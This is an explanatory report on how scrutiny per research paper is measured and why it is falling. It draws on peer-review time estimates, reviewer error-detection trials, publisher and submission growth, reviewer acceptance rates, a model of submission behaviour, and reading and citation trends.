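# Scrutiny per paper as research output grows faster than reviewers and readers

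## What scrutiny per paper is and how it can be measured

Scrutiny per paper is the effort that experts or machines spend judging the claims in research papers, divided by the number of papers. A research paper reports what its authors believe they have found, and other people need some reason to trust it before they build on it. Peer review provides part of that reason. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few other researchers in the field, who judge whether the methods and evidence support the conclusions. Readers scrutinize the paper further when they study it, use its results or repeat its experiments. All of this takes time from people who also have their own research to do.

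The number of papers has grown for centuries, and AI systems now produce papers too. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of AI agents (language models that use software tools and run in a loop) a research area and telling them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the researchers estimate they would need months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they do not yet know how much of the rest is correct or new.

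### Where errors can come to light

A check is an act that could have shown a finding to be wrong, such as a reviewer working through a proof, a reader rerunning the code or a laboratory repeating the experiment. Suppose a team writes up a clinical trial in which a new treatment did better than the old one. Several people may check the paper over time, and they can notice different faults.

Journals assume that authors check their work before submitting it and that reviewers then check it a second time. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that this assumption fails once a researcher can produce more work than they can check.

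An editor then screens the manuscript. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) gives estimates, which it calls speculative, that of every 100 submissions editors reject about 45 without consulting reviewers (a desk rejection), reject 25 after review and accept 30. Editors screen for interest as well as correctness. For example, Moreno, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Complex Networks*, wants a submission to offer a clear advance (*Peer Review at Capacity*, 2026). Some of the work is clerical. Staff at the PLOS journals check that a trial report states that it complies with CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials. They will catch a missing statement, but they cannot tell from the statement whether the team ran the trial as described.

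Peer reviewers read more closely. They can see that a trial had no proper control group or that the conclusion goes further than the results. They usually cannot see mistakes in the data or code because they seldom have either, and according to the 2008 commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* they would not realistically have time to check them anyway. Much of what review changes is presentation. In the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff compared seven articles published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the submitted manuscripts. Of the 206 substantive changes they counted, nearly half supplied missing information, almost a third removed surplus information, and 6.8% corrected inaccuracies. The sample is tiny, and the comparison cannot show how many inaccuracies remained, but the results fit Moreno's view that peer review never guaranteed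 correctness and that it contributes by exposing claims to informed criticism.

After publication, readers can also find errors in a paper, and some of them know things the reviewers did not. *Is Cybermedicine Killing You?* describes a flawed review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic summaries of medical evidence. Press coverage happened to bring the review to the attention of Gunther Eysenbach, a journal editor who had read many of the studies it pooled, and he soon told a journalist that it looked wrong. According to the paper, the errors might have gone unnoticed for a while without the publicity.

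Downstream use, meaning later work that relies on a finding, can expose an error when that work fails, but it can also pass the error on. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives the example of a relative risk (how much more likely an outcome is in one group than in another) misreported as 1.70 when the true estimate was 1.07. A typical epidemiological study contains dozens of such estimates, and an analyst may copy a wrong one into a policy calculation without causing any failure that would expose it.

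Replication is the most direct test, since another team gathers new data and checks whether the result recurs. It can reveal chance findings that careful reading cannot. But it is expensive, and a failed replication does not show whether the first team erred or the conditions differed.

Corrections come last, and they record only the checks that found an error. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, a 2019 study, found published errata for 24 of 127 articles on clinical trials. The errata listed 38 errors, six of them major enough to affect a study's conclusions. The other 103 articles may have had no errors, or nobody may have found them. Retraction, the withdrawal of a whole paper, has the same limit. *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 overview, notes that nonsense papers generated by a program called SCIgen passed peer review, and calls retraction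 necessary but fallible.

### Average effort and coverage

Scrutiny per paper is the total effort spent checking a body of papers, divided by the number of papers. Coverage is the share of their findings that are checked at least once. Either can change while the other stays the same. For example, suppose reviewers have ten hours to check ten papers, each with one finding.

| How reviewers spend the ten hours | Average hours per paper | Coverage |
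|---|---|---|
| One hour on each of ten papers | 1 | 100% |
| Two hours on each of five papers | 1 | 50% |
| Five hours on each of two papers | 1 | 20% |

The average is one hour in every row, but the number of unchecked papers rises from zero to eight. A field's average scrutiny per paper could therefore stay steady while a growing share of its papers goes unchecked.

Higher coverage is not always better. If the errors in these papers take three hours to find, spreading the time evenly gives full coverage but finds none of them. Hours are also an imperfect measure of depth. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), an economic model of peer review, separates the intensity of a review from the reviewer time it takes, because a broad project may take longer to review even when the reviewer examines it less deeply. Editors can see when a report arrives late, but Moreno notes that a loss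 of depth is harder to measure and perhaps more damaging.

### Counts that stand in for checks

Nobody keeps a register of checks, so researchers count things that journals and databases already record.

The number of reviews is the closest substitute for a direct measure of scrutiny. Aczel and colleagues count one researcher's work in one round as a review, so a single manuscript generates several. They estimate that, on average, authors submit a manuscript to two journals before one accepts it. New reviewers at the second journal repeat part of the earlier assessment, which raises the number of reviews without adding to coverage. Reviews on Publons, a site that records reviewers' work, averaged about 390 words, but length is not much help because Aczel and colleagues could find no way to convert words into hours.

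Invitations are a worse substitute, since many lead to no review. Austrian social scientists surveyed for *The political economy of academic publishing* received about 16.7 requests each in 2019 and wrote about 7.55 reviews. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* cites an analysis of 19 journals in which more than 113,000 of over 180,000 invited reviewers did not accept. A falling acceptance rate also does not prove that total reviewing has fallen. Achim observes that the rate describes responses to individual requests, while review capacity, the total reviewing effort available in a period, also depends on how many people editors can ask. Counting those people is not enough either, because the work can be concentrated among a few of them. Moreno cites a study of biomedicine in which potential capacity exceeded demand under several assumptions, yet 20% of researchers did between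 69% and 94% of the reviews.

Citations and downloads are even less direct measures of checking. A citation is some evidence of attention, but an author can cite a result without testing it and so repeat a mistake. A download shows only that somebody fetched a file. These counts can also miss real checks, because a reader who works through a proof and finds it sound usually leaves no public record.

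### How much one review catches

Even an accurate count of reviews wouldn't measure how much a review accomplishes. Medical journals tested this by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported.

Godlee (1998) reported one such trial, run with Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn, in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*. They took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. They randomly assigned the reviewers to five groups, varying whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. One group did not know it was in a study. Of the 420, 221 returned reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and no one commented on more than five. The groups did not differ significantly.

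A larger trial at the *BMJ*, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training improves reviewing. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They randomised 609 reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Reviewers were asked to review the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after training, and the third about six months after. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis, reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training raised the average on the second paper from 2.13 in the control group to about three in each trained group, but by the third paper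 the difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

These figures probably understate what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has found enough to condemn a paper has little reason to keep looking, as Schroter and colleagues acknowledge. A participant in a *BMJ* test with eight inserted errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look further if the journal wanted more. Reviewers were better at judging the whole paper than at finding its individual errors. Even in the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But that depended on each paper having nine major faults. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors, and under 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, the fault reviewers caught most often.

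For a paper with only one serious error, the rate at which reviewers catch each error matters more than the rate at which they reject papers. If two reviewers work independently and each has a 29% chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.71², or about 50%. The real figure is likely to be lower, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch, and a second reviewer then adds little. A review can therefore count fully towards coverage and still leave a serious error in place. If half of all flawed findings get one review, and reviewers catch the flaw three times in ten, checking exposes 15% of all flawed findings.

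The trials are also limited to medical research and human reviewers between the 1990s and the early 2000s, and about half of the eligible *BMJ* reviewers declined to take part. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) compared reviewers on unaltered manuscripts, using 119 real trial reports and asking whether nine aspects of each were adequately reported. The usual peer review was right about 5.03 of the nine on average. Early-career researchers using an online checklist were right about 6.39, which suggests that a narrow, well-specified task can make up for some lack of experience. However, checking whether reporting is complete is easier than detecting a wrong result.

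### The hours spent and the growth they have to match

In the best-known estimate of total effort, Aczel and colleagues calculated that reviewers spent about 130.8 million hours on peer review in 2020. They started with the 4.7 million articles that the Dimensions database listed for that year. Assuming that journals accept 55% of the manuscripts they send to reviewers, they calculated that another 3.85 million were reviewed and rejected. They counted three reviews for each accepted manuscript and two for each rejected one, for a total of 21.8 million reviews at six hours each.

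Dividing by the number of published articles gives roughly 28 hours each. About 18 of those hours went to the accepted manuscript and the other ten to rejected manuscripts.

The least reliable figure is the six hours per review, which comes from a survey in which reviewers recalled how long their last review had taken. Other surveys gave averages or medians between five and 8.5 hours. The 2016 meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports a mean of just under two hours in the *BMJ* trial, where reviewers recorded their time on each paper. Those reviewers were working unpaid on test papers, so they may have hurried. But at two hours a review, the world total would fall to about 44 million hours, or about nine per article. The total could also be too low, because Aczel and colleagues leave out editors' work and any journal missing from Dimensions. Older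 totals vary too much to show a trend. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* cites 15 million hours by 2010, while Aczel and colleagues cite 63.4 million for biomedicine alone in 2015.

The number of papers is easier to follow. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases with records going back as far as the seventeenth century and found that the accumulated stock of publications grew by 4.10% a year overall, doubling every 17.3 years. Yearly output would rise at the same rate if exponential growth were steady, but growth varied, and a model with five periods, each with its own rate, fitted the data best. Achim cites an estimate by Larsen and von Ins of about 4% to 6% growth a year for much of the twentieth century, which means doubling every 12 to 18 years. Reviewing hours must grow as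 fast as the number of papers to keep scrutiny per paper constant.

For a long time they may have come close, because the growth in output may have come from new researchers, who can review papers as well as write them. Aczel and colleagues cite a study which found that researchers' individual publication rate had not increased after adjusting for the number of authors on each paper. They infer that publications may have risen more because a growing economy supports more researchers. If output rises because each researcher produces more, as it can with AI, the extra papers bring no new reviewers. Journals were already growing faster than the long-run rate after 2016.

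## Journals since 2016: more articles, and reviewers who decline more often

Journals published about 2.82 million articles in 2022, up 47% from 1.92 million in 2016, according to *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024). The count covers only journals that appear in both Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that vet journals before listing them, so it leaves out many weaker ones. The paper gives a growth rate of about 5.6% a year, but its totals imply 6.6%, at which output doubles in less than 11 years. At the long-run rate that Bornmann and colleagues found, doubling takes about 17 years.

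The number of researchers has grown more slowly than the number of articles. Hanson and colleagues found that articles outpaced both new PhDs in OECD countries and the working hours of researchers worldwide. The comparison is rough, partly because the latest researcher numbers are projections from a trend line. Still, it suggests that growth in the number of researchers no longer explains most of the growth in articles, though Aczel and colleagues thought it might for earlier decades. Since 2016 the average researcher has had more papers to write, review and read. Hanson and colleagues would welcome some of the growth, for example where researchers in poorer countries have gained access to journals. Those researchers could also review papers.

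### Special issues and fast acceptance

Besides total articles, Hanson and colleagues used data requests and publishers' websites to track four indicators for the large publishers: the share of articles in special issues, the time from submission to acceptance, the rejection rate, and a ratio they call impact inflation. The ratio divides a journal's average citations per article by a second score that limits how much any single source can contribute. A high ratio suggests that a few journals, perhaps including the journal itself, supply many of the citations.

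Five publishers accounted for just over 70% of the increase in articles: MDPI (27%), Elsevier (16%), Frontiers (11%), Springer (9.5%) and Wiley (7%). Elsevier and Springer mostly spread their extra articles over more journals. MDPI and Frontiers, which charge authors a fee for each published article, put far more articles into each journal, most of them in special issues. A special issue is a collection on one theme for which a journal invites contributions, often run by a guest editor. The table gives some of the figures from Hanson and colleagues.

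| Publisher | Articles in 2022 | Change since 2016 | In special issues | Days to acceptance | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPI | 264,000 | +1,080% | 88% | 37 | 40% |
| Frontiers | 114,000 | +675% | 69% | 72 | 48% |
| Hindawi | 39,000 | +139% | 62% | 83 | 74% |
| Elsevier | 498,000 | +41% | no usable data | 134 | 71% |
| Springer | 251,000 | +52% | 3% | 157 | not available |
| PLOS | 19,000 | −23% | 1% | 198 | 59% |

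Charging authors does not by itself produce this pattern. PLOS also charges them, and it publishes few special issues and shrank over the period.

*What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) describes special issues as mainly a marketing tool, since they let a publisher solicit manuscripts it might not otherwise receive. It cites an analysis by Paolo Crosetto, one of Hanson's co-authors, who attributed MDPI's growth to special issues and quick decisions. Crosetto still considered the speed an advantage. That view is defensible, because a manuscript can spend weeks waiting for an editor to open it, and cutting that delay does not reduce scrutiny.

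Times to acceptance at MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi became both shorter and more alike, and the similarity is harder to explain away. Publishers that cover many fields should have widely varying times, because reviewers may ask for a few changes to the wording or for a new experiment, and an experiment takes longer with mice than with fruit flies. One would expect the similarity in times if reviewers seldom asked for substantial work, although dates alone cannot show what the reviewers wrote. Between 2016 and 2022, the rejection rate fell by eight percentage points at MDPI, while it rose by 14 at Frontiers. Within MDPI and Hindawi, however, journals that relied more on special issues rejected fewer manuscripts.

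### The Hindawi retractions

Hindawi is the clearest case of what thin review can let through. When Wiley bought the publisher in 2021, paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake or worthless papers to authors, had already placed papers in its journals. Mass retractions followed, and in 2023 Wiley decided to close the brand. Hanson and colleagues cite a study by Dorothy Bishop that found Hindawi's special-issue articles were more likely to involve paper mills than its ordinary ones. Guest editors handle many special issues, and they tend to know a journal's standards less well than its board does.

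Hindawi would not have stood out as a problem on the usual indicators. It reported rejecting 74% of manuscripts in 2022, the highest rate in the table, although it does not explain how it calculates the figure. It also took longer to accept papers than MDPI or Frontiers. A journal can reject most submissions and still unknowingly accept fabricated ones.

*Tortured phrases* (2021) examined an established journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, and found 111 overlapping groups of ten or more papers that shared submission, revision and acceptance dates. In one group, 23 papers belonged to the same special issue, which was missing from the journal's online list of special issues. *Tortured phrases* treats the identical dates as a possible sign of overloaded editors.

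### Submissions in 2025 and early 2026

Submissions have lately grown faster than published articles. Springer Nature received more than 2.3 million submissions and published 482,000 articles in 2024, according to UKSG's *Springer Nature's first annual report as a public company* (2025). In 2025 it received 3.1 million submissions, an increase of more than 30%, and published 539,000 research articles, about 12% more. It published about 21 articles for every 100 submissions in 2024 and 17 in 2025. Elsevier's submissions rose by more than 20% in 2025 and its published articles by 10%, according to MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. The 10% rise is consistent with the totals from RELX, Elsevier's parent company, of 720,000 articles for 2024 and over 795,000 for 2025.

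Submission totals overstate the number of new papers. A manuscript rejected by Springer Nature and then submitted to Elsevier appears in both publishers' totals, but it also needs reviewers both times.

The most recent figures come from ScholarOne, a system that many publishers use to handle submissions and reviews. Dahl, who manages it at Silverchair, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that journals on the system received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The previous year's increase was 17%, which makes the increase over two years about 56%. The total also rises when new journals join the system, so growth per journal may be lower.

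Submissions grew most at the smallest journals, rising 81% at those with fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, compared with 20% at those with more than 1,500. Some of this gap is probably statistical, because journals picked for a low count will include several that had unusually few submissions that quarter. Dahl also suggests that researchers in growing fields are finding accessible journals, or that people are sending hasty AI-assisted manuscripts to the journals least able to screen them. These two explanations cannot be distinguished with the available data.

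Editors have responded by rejecting more manuscripts themselves. Dahl reports that decisions on ScholarOne rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025, and desk rejections by 72%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, so acceptances rose by only about 17%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many manuscripts reached reviewers. If ScholarOne's journals in 2022 matched Aczel and colleagues' estimate of 25 rejections after review for every 30 acceptances, editors desk-rejected about 48% of manuscripts that year and 58% in 2025. On that assumption, the number sent for review rose by about 16% between those years, far less than the number submitted. Editors would have rejected most of the extra submissions without review.

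### Invitations, acceptances and reviews

ScholarOne also records whom editors invite to review and how those people respond. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) found that researchers had declined or ignored a growing share of invitations since 2020. NISO, the US information standards organisation, summarised the company's 2026 report in *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). According to that summary, the pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018 and the number of invitations by more than 100%. The share of invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to secure each reviewer, up from 2.3 in 2018, according to American Nurse.

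The summaries give slightly different dates. NISO dates the 22% rate to 2024, while Silverchair describes a record that runs to 2025. A reader commenting on Dahl's post read the earlier edition as showing a fall of almost a third by 2024, which would make more sense if the 22% rate belonged to 2025. The calculation below does not depend on the year. It sets the pool and the number of invitations in 2018 at 100 each and assumes that invitations exactly doubled, the lower limit of "more than 100%".

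| | 2018 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| People in the reviewer pool | 100 | 154 |
| Invitations | 100 | 200 |
| Acceptance rate | 43% | 22% |
| Accepted invitations | 43 | 44 |
| Invitations per person | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Accepted invitations per person | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The total number of reviews probably did not fall. Twice as many invitations at about half the acceptance rate yield almost the same number of reviewers, and if invitations rose by 150%, reviews rose by about 28%. Reviews per person almost certainly fell, by about a third in the table. To keep them level, invitations would have had to triple, and an increase of 200% would not have been reported as "over 100%".

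Reviews per submission probably fell too. The published figures do not include ScholarOne's submissions for 2018, but decisions rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025. If invitations doubled and journals handled at least as many manuscripts in 2022 as in 2018, reviews per submission fell by at least 28%. Invitations would have had to reach about 2.8 times their 2018 level to prevent any fall.

It is much less clear whether each manuscript sent out for review now gets fewer reviews. If the number of these manuscripts rose by 16%, as estimated, reviews per manuscript fell by about 12%, but there was no fall if invitations grew by 127% instead of 100%. Editors may well have kept to their usual two or three reviewers per manuscript and sent a smaller share of manuscripts out for review.

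The flat total also mainly reflects how many reviews editors wanted, because they keep inviting people until enough of them agree. It therefore doesn't establish the most that reviewers can supply. If reviewers were at capacity, there would be manuscripts that editors wanted to send out for review but could not, and ScholarOne's published figures do not include those. The figures also do not show how many people agreed to review but never delivered a report, or how carefully the others read.

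Finding reviewers has become time-consuming. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. At 4.5 invitations per reviewer, that is about 18 days of waiting for each reviewer who agrees, although an editor can wait for several people at once. Even so, the shortage has not, on the whole, delayed published papers. The time between submission and acceptance has been falling, and the 2025 report found that its biggest one-year drop came in 2024.

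### Why more reviewers say no

People in the field disagree about how bad this is. RoRI's *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), for which the research institute conducted 39 interviews with funders, publishers and others, concludes that peer review is at a breaking point. Silverchair's 2026 report describes it as strained and inefficient but still working. Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot* (2026) describes a survey of 139 editors of Australian journals, who named finding qualified reviewers among their biggest difficulties. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, cite studies from several fields in which reviewers have become more likely to decline, along with one exception.

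Fatigue is the usual explanation. Invitations per person rose by about 30% in the calculation above, which seems too little to halve the acceptance rate. But that figure is an average, and editors distribute their requests unevenly. Kochetkov, in *Do we need (r)evolution in peer review?* (2026), cites a 2018 Publons study in which about 10% of reviewers wrote about half of the reviews. Moreno, who compares these reviewers to hubs in a network, says that editors return to them because they are reliable, that they decline more as requests accumulate, and that each refusal shifts the burden to someone else. The pandemic may have made matters worse. Bergstrom and Gross told UW News that it led many researchers to reconsider their commitments, and that willingness to review has not fully recovered.

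In Silverchair's poll, 59% of reviewers named the technology as their biggest challenge, and only 21% named finding the time. This is weak evidence against reviewer fatigue, because the poll appeared on screen when people finished a review or submitted a manuscript, and anyone who had declined to review for lack of time was unlikely to see it.

Silverchair puts much of the blame for declined invitations on poor targeting. It reports that the methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and that an existing relationship with the reviewer works best. This explanation is plausible, but editors presumably invite acquaintances when they expect them to accept, and would exhaust their goodwill by relying on them for every review.

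Bad targeting of the additional invitations cannot explain the whole decline either. If the first 100 invitations still produced 43 acceptances, as in 2018, the second 100 produced only one, since the total is 44. Even e-mails to strangers should produce more than that. Either the people editors would have invited anyway have become less willing to review, or editors have replaced personal requests with impersonal ones throughout. Bergstrom and Gross think the form of the invitation matters. A handwritten note with a manuscript showed that the editor wanted a particular person's opinion. An e-mail is much weaker evidence of that, and researchers now feel freer to ignore it.

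The rewards for reviewing have also shrunk. Reviewers used to see important work before other people did, but preprints now let everyone see it early. More academics hold short-term posts, where unpaid and unseen work does little for their careers. Universities reward publishing and mostly ignore reviewing. Bizz Buzz's *Peer review is failing and science pays the price*, which covers the same Australian study, reports that authors who have just published often refuse to review for others. In Silverchair's poll, 23% of reviewers said that payment would make the biggest difference to their work, while 51% chose automated checks for misconduct.

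Plenty of people could review, however. The pool on ScholarOne has grown by half, and its geography has changed. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of reviews rose by 93% from South Asia, 80% from Southeast Asia and 63% from East Asia, but fell slightly from Western Europe and North America. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are also more likely to accept an invitation than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Yet Bergstrom and Gross note that researchers outside the West have increased their output faster than their share of invitations. They suspect the make-up of editorial boards is the cause, since editors invite people they know. This fits the biomedical study Moreno cites, in which potential reviewing capacity exceeded demand.

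A large pool of reviewers does not guarantee a competent one for every paper. Moreno's journal receives manuscripts that combine network theory, statistical physics and a third subject, and nobody can judge all the parts equally well. The reviewer must also be independent of the authors and free that month. Wider recruitment could therefore relieve much of the shortage in large fields but less in specialised ones.

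### How poor reviewing can attract more submissions

Bergstrom and Gross offer another explanation, in which the shortage of reviewers partly reinforces itself. Authors usually have some idea of how good their work is, and they avoid sending weak papers to selective journals because rejection wastes time. This saves reviewers a great deal of effort, but it depends on authors believing that reviewers can tell a weak paper from a strong one.

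Their model, adapted from work on research grants by Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani, has one selective journal with room for a fixed share k of all manuscripts and a second journal that publishes everything else. Manuscript quality θ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Authors have a noisy impression of θ, and reviewers give it a noisy score. The noise has standard deviation σX for authors and σY for reviewers. An author loses c by submitting to the selective journal, which includes the delay if the paper is rejected, and gains an extra reward v if it is accepted.

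Two conditions determine who submits. An author tries the selective journal if the expected reward exceeds the cost, which requires a chance of acceptance above c/v, the cost divided by the value of acceptance. If acceptance is worth five times the cost, a chance above 20% is enough. The journal sets its required score so that accepted manuscripts exactly fill its space.

Now suppose that reviewing becomes less accurate. Luck matters more, so a strong paper has less of an advantage over a weak one. If the same authors submitted and the journal set its standard so that the least confident of them still had a 20% chance, the stronger authors would succeed less often than before and the journal would have empty pages. It therefore has to set a lower standard than that. Authors who had been just below the cut-off for submitting now have more than a 20% chance, so they submit as well.

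If a journal has room for 20% of manuscripts, the reward is five times the cost, and σX and σY both equal 1, the equations imply that about 55% of authors submit. Doubling σY to 2 raises that share to about 66%, which gives reviewers a fifth more to read although the journal publishes the same number of papers.

Bergstrom and Gross add that when submissions rise, editors must ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less accurate ones, so reviewing becomes less accurate (σY increases) as the number of manuscripts under review grows. Less accurate reviewing in turn attracts more long-shot submissions, so a temporary surge can have lasting effects. This might help explain why reviewers' behaviour has not returned to normal since the pandemic.

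The loop adds more when accuracy falls faster, but the paper assumes how quickly it falls rather than measuring it. One of its illustrations sets σY at 0.25 plus the square root of the share of manuscripts under review. Doubling the reward for publication from five to ten times the cost raises the share of authors who submit to about 74% if accuracy stays fixed at σY = 1, and to about 76% under this formula, so the higher reward accounts for nearly all of the increase. In the 2025 preprint, Bergstrom and Gross acknowledge that the loop could in principle continue until every author submits everything, but they consider this unlikely.

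Competition between journals adds to the reviewing load. With several selective journals, a rejected author can try the next one, and each attempt needs new reviewers. The higher standard deters some authors from submitting, but the rest submit repeatedly. In the paper's numerical example, the journals publish better papers on average, but total reviewing rises. Noisy reviews make this worse because an author then learns little from a rejection about whether to give up.

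In the model, desk rejection helps as long as editors are reasonably good judges. For a single journal, it improves the quality of published papers, spares reviewers and reduces wasted submissions. Journals that share reviewers have less reason to use it. Each journal gets the full benefit of another review, but tiring out the reviewer also hurts the other journals, so each desk-rejects less than would be best for the group.

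The model fixes each paper's quality from the start, so it leaves out the possibility that authors respond to careless reviewing by taking less care over the paper. It also leaves out journals' specialisation by subject and anything rejected authors learn from the reviews. Quality in the model means how much a paper deserves a place in a selective journal, not whether its findings are correct. The model therefore shows how noisy reviewing sends good papers to the wrong journal, but not how many errors get into print.

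The recent growth also looks different from what the loop would produce on its own. Long shots should go mainly to prestigious journals, but Dahl found the fastest growth at the smallest and least selective ones. MDPI and Frontiers, which together supplied 38% of the increase measured by Hanson and colleagues, have no fixed number of places to fill and earn more when they publish more. Bergstrom and Gross say that similar forces act on journals at every level, and authors can overreach at any of them. Still, the model explains the pressure on selective journals better than it explains the total number of articles.

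### What might relieve the pressure

Higher submission fees would discourage authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted, but Bergstrom and Gross expect them to favour authors at wealthy institutions. They are more hopeful about paying reviewers. Journals that depend on volunteers can't raise wages to attract more reviewers, as a business short of workers could. In recent trials, modest payments sped up reviewing, at least in the short run. But people who now review out of duty may start to compare the payment with what their time is worth, and do less. One advantage of payment is that a journal can try it without waiting for others. Journals could also offer prizes for the most helpful reviews, which would reward care as well as speed.

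Other proposals would make better use of the hours reviewers already give. Accepted papers often go through two or more rounds of review, and editors could judge more of the revisions themselves. That would free reviewers for other manuscripts, though a second look from them might have caught problems the editor missed. Journals could also pass a rejected paper's reviews on to the next journal, which avoids this drawback if the new editor can still ask for another opinion. Reviewers would not have to repeat work, and the new editor would know which faults had already been found.

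The remaining option is to reduce the number of papers. Bergstrom and Gross suggested to UW News that universities judge candidates for jobs and promotion on their best two or three publications rather than their full list. Researchers would then gain little from an extra minor paper. But the rule could also make it more important to get those few papers into prestigious journals, and in the model, researchers submit more papers when the reward for publishing in a selective journal is higher.

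## How readers and citations are spread over a growing literature

Readers could catch what reviewers miss, if they have the time. Donald King began surveying US academics about their reading in 1977, and Carol Tenopir later joined him. Respondents report how many articles they read in the past month and how long they spent on the most recent one. An article counts as read only if the person got past the title and abstract. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) compares the results for scientists and social scientists over 35 years. The hours in the table are the other two figures multiplied together.

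| Survey | Articles read per person per year | Minutes per article | Hours of reading per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| 2005 | 281 | 31 | 145 |
| 2012 | 264 | 30.8 | 135 |

Between 1977 and 2005, scientists nearly doubled the number of articles they read, mostly after 1993, as journals went online. They did it largely by spending less time on each article, so their total reading time rose by only about a fifth. The number of articles read then stopped rising, and the time spent on each stopped falling. Tenopir and colleagues suggest that half an hour may be close to the least time anyone needs to read an article usefully.

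The small drop after 2005 may not reflect a real change. Fewer than 8% of the academics surveyed in 2012 replied, the universities differed between surveys, and all the figures rely on memory. Scientific American also notes that the definition of reading does not distinguish skimming from careful study, although 64% of respondents in 2012 said they had read their last article with great care.

Whether reading time per paper has fallen also depends on the number of readers. If the number of scientists grew as fast as the number of papers between 1977 and 2012, the average paper got slightly more reading time in 2012 than in 1977, from more people who each spent less time on it. Since 2016, however, the number of articles has grown faster than the number of researchers. For example, if the number of researchers grew by 20% and the number of articles by 47%, and each researcher spent as much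 time reading as before, reading time per article would fall by 18%.

Newer surveys give little sign that researchers are reading more articles to compensate. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019) reports that respondents to an international survey in 2018 read about 239 articles a year. They spent a mean of 58.7 minutes on each, almost twice the 2012 figure, but the median rose only from 25 minutes to 30. The 2018 sample also included many students and engineers, and younger people reported spending much longer on each article, so the two surveys do not establish a trend. Elsevier's own surveys found that researchers read 10% fewer articles in 2019 than in 2011 and spent 11% more time looking for them, according to Research Information's *Avoiding extra sifts and longer shifts*.

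AI may be changing how researchers read. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 58% of researchers in Elsevier's 2025 survey had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier, and that 61%, presumably of those users, have AI find and summarise new studies. A summary can lead researchers to a paper they would have missed, but those who read only the summary cannot notice a flaw in the methods unless the summary includes it.

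### More citations with less reading

Citations per paper have meanwhile risen because reference lists have become longer. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) reports that the average article had nine references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. In *Nature*, the average rose from seven in 1970 to 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) report in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that the average at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from about 11 in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then fell to 55 in 2024. They could not establish why it fell.

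The total number of references grows very fast because there are more papers and their reference lists are getting longer. In *The Memory of Science*, Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) analysed 837 million references from papers published between 1965 and 2012. References per paper grew by 1.8% a year, and the total number of references doubled about every 12 years.

This growth can hide a fall in how much each paper is read. Suppose that 100 researchers each write one paper a year, spend 100 hours reading the previous year's papers and cite 20 of them. Later, the same researchers each write two papers a year and list 30 references in each, but have no more time to read. In both periods, the previous year's output was the same as the current year's.

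| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 100 | 200 |
| Total hours of reading | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total references | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Citations per paper | 20 | 30 |
| Hours of reading per paper | 100 | 50 |
| Hours of reading per citation | 5 | 1.7 |

Each paper gets half as much reading and 50% more citations. Researchers can cite a paper without reading it, let alone testing it. Longer reference lists also give careful readers more to verify. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) projects at least five more references per paper each decade and warns that readers will find them increasingly hard to check.

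### How quickly citations fade

*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) examines how long papers continue to be cited. It covers articles and reviews in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics published up to 2010, mainly the most-cited 10%. A paper's yearly citations usually peak two to seven years after publication and then decline, in most cases roughly exponentially. The study defines a paper's half-life as the time from that peak to the last year in which the paper received at least half its peak number of citations.

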